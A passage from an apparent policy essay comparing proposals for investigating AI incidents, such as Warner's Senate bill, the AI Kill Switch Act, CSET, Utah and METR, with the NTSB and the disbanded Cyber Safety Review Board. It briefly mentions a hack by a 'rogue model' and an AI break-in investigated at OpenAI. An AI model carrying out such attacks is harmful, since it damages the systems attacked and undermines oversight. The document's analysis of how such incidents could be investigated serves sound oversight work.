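The Cyber Safety Review Board examined Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and the 2023 break-in to email accounts hosted by Microsoft (Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS guts board investigating Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon*). Its recommendations were for companies, government agencies and individuals, none of whom had to respond, and there seems to be no public record of what became of each one. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. That is a better reply than the NTSB often gets, but it doesn't show which recommendations Microsoft carried out.

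On 20 January 2025 the new Trump administration ended all memberships of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (SecureWorld (2025)). The board had just begun to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telecommunications companies. A dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to settle how to run an investigation. Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected any new members to start the Salt Typhoon review almost from scratch, even with the interview notes (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)). Senators including Mark Warner later urged the department to bring the board back (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*).

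The board therefore lasted about three years, less time than the NTSB usually spends following up on a single recommendation. Even with perfect records, it could not have asked Microsoft or anyone else for an update in 2026, because it no longer existed.

A president can end a board that exists only by presidential order. Creating the next one by law would help, but may not be enough. In the same weeks, the administration fired the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency. That left too few members for a quorum, so the agency could not continue its work (Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*). A durable board also needs members whom a president can't easily remove, or rules that let it keep working with empty seats.

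### What the AI proposals contain

DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November, during a series of technology outages, that a bipartisan bill would create a cyber and AI review board. This would be the closest successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board. A board created by Congress would have a firmer legal basis than the old one. The bill's sponsors also want safeguards for AI agents that the federal government uses. The new board's effectiveness would depend largely on whether companies had to respond to its recommendations and whether it kept a public file on them.

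Senator Warner's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to develop technical evaluations and best practices, but the board's listed duties do not include investigating incidents (U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026)). The bill would also set up a voluntary incident database. Companies could report near misses, because the definition of a safety incident covers events that materially increase danger, and reports about the same event would share one identifier. This would make repeated incidents much easier to count. The bill's heaviest penalty, at least $100,000 a day, is for releasing a frontier model without first giving the National Security Agency access to it. That penalty would not apply to failing to fix the cause of an incident. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July without any co-sponsors (AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of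 2026* (2026)).

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the same month, does authorize the Department of Homeland Security to order a leading AI company to shut down a dangerous model or limit its use, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records that investigators need (Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026)). Like grounding an aircraft, such an order can stop the immediate harm, but someone still has to find the fault and check the repair before the model goes back into use.

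*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes an agency much closer to the NTSB. This independent body would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and issue safety recommendations. Companies would have to report some incidents, and anyone could report others. The proposal's summary describes the agency's findings as feedback for developers and regulators, with no duty on either to respond. An agency built that way would start with the NTSB's role but without the required replies, long-term tracking of recommendations and public database that make the NTSB hard to ignore.

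Utah could try something on a smaller scale. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts some companies from certain rules while it watches how their products perform. Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, wrote a framework for how the office should respond when one of those products causes harm. Officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together to prevent further harm, and companies in the programme would sign a pledge to publish the findings (StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*).

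The pledge is only partly voluntary, because a company that wants the exemption would have to sign it. Utah could use the same leverage to require a progress report after six months, at almost no extra cost. But the pledge would not cover companies that never ask for an exemption, since they have no reason to sign.

METR's proposal would investigate causes most thoroughly. Before its brief inquiry at OpenAI, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators could run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

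The inquiry that followed fell well short of this. METR had asked for the right things but had no way to require them.

The strongest powers appear in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), a proposal by a researcher at Apollo Research. It would have developers write a "national security case" before each release, a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur break into a power company, evidence that the model had done so would be reportable even if nobody lost electricity.

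The agency could then investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security, including those that had not yet had the incident. This addresses the risk of the same failure recurring at another company, which most of the other proposals rely on companies to prevent voluntarily. It also gives one agency the roles of investigator and regulator, which aviation keeps separate. Ortega modeled the proposal on the NTSB's investigations and the FAA's rules, so a version with two agencies would be easy to design, though slower and more expensive.

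| Proposal | Who would investigate | What would happen to the findings | Why a company would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Senate bill | The risk board would develop evaluations and best practices | A public database would collect incidents | Voluntary, apart from testing before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies would preserve records for investigators | The government could order a shutdown or limit | Fines of up to $20 million per violation |
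| CSET | An independent agency | Safety recommendations | Persuasion |
| Utah framework | Officials, developers and industry experts together | Companies would publish them | To stay in the state's programme |
| METR | Independent researchers, as leaders or reviewers | Researchers would compare planned fixes with the causes | Goodwill and public pressure |
| Ortega | A government agency | The agency could turn them into requirements for all relevant developers | Legal obligation |

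None of these proposals makes an independent monitor a main element, though one could be added to any of them. METR's investigators would judge a fix before the company carried it out, which is useful but can't show whether the company finished it. Monitoring may work better for AI incidents than for bushfires, because a monitor with access to a model could rerun the original incident a year later and see whether the new version still fails.

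### Objections to an AI investigation body

Companies worry that a thorough investigation would help people sue them, and some may keep fewer records as a result. In aviation, American law partly addresses this worry by keeping the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, while leaving injured people free to obtain the underlying facts and make their own case. Congress could extend the same protection to an AI board, but a voluntary inquiry like METR's can't create it. A duty to preserve records, as in the Kill Switch Act, would address companies' reluctance to keep them.

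Secrecy is a harder problem, because a full account of an AI break-in could teach others to repeat it. Warner's bill would let its board meet in private to discuss classified information, security weaknesses or "proprietary business information", and the last category could cover almost everything about how a company trains a model. But follow-up requires less disclosure than investigation. A board can report that a company has completed a recommendation or missed its deadline without describing the weakness. Outsiders would then have to trust the board's judgement, which makes its independence more important.

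That independence is hard to secure because so many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Warner's board would include experts from developers as well as outsiders. Members would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions from which they or their employers would directly benefit. With so few leading developers, almost any finding against one of them benefits its rivals, so a strict reading of that rule could leave the industry's experts little to vote on. The NTSB's practice seems better suited to the problem. The agency relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help, but its own staff write the analysis and its members vote on the conclusions.

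A board investigating an AI incident could issue early recommendations, as the NTSB does when a danger is urgent. METR also suggests narrower initial investigations to establish basic facts. These steps could help answer the objection that investigations are too slow for AI. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and the NTSB took a year to investigate the Washington collision, by which time developers will have changed their models.

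Early recommendations may rest on too little evidence, a risk Ireton notes for public inquiries. In the OpenAI inquiry, for example, the investigators' understanding of the attack was still changing during their last visit. A sensible board would use its early recommendations to contain the danger, for instance by cutting an agent's internet access, and wait for the full investigation before recommending how to retrain the model.
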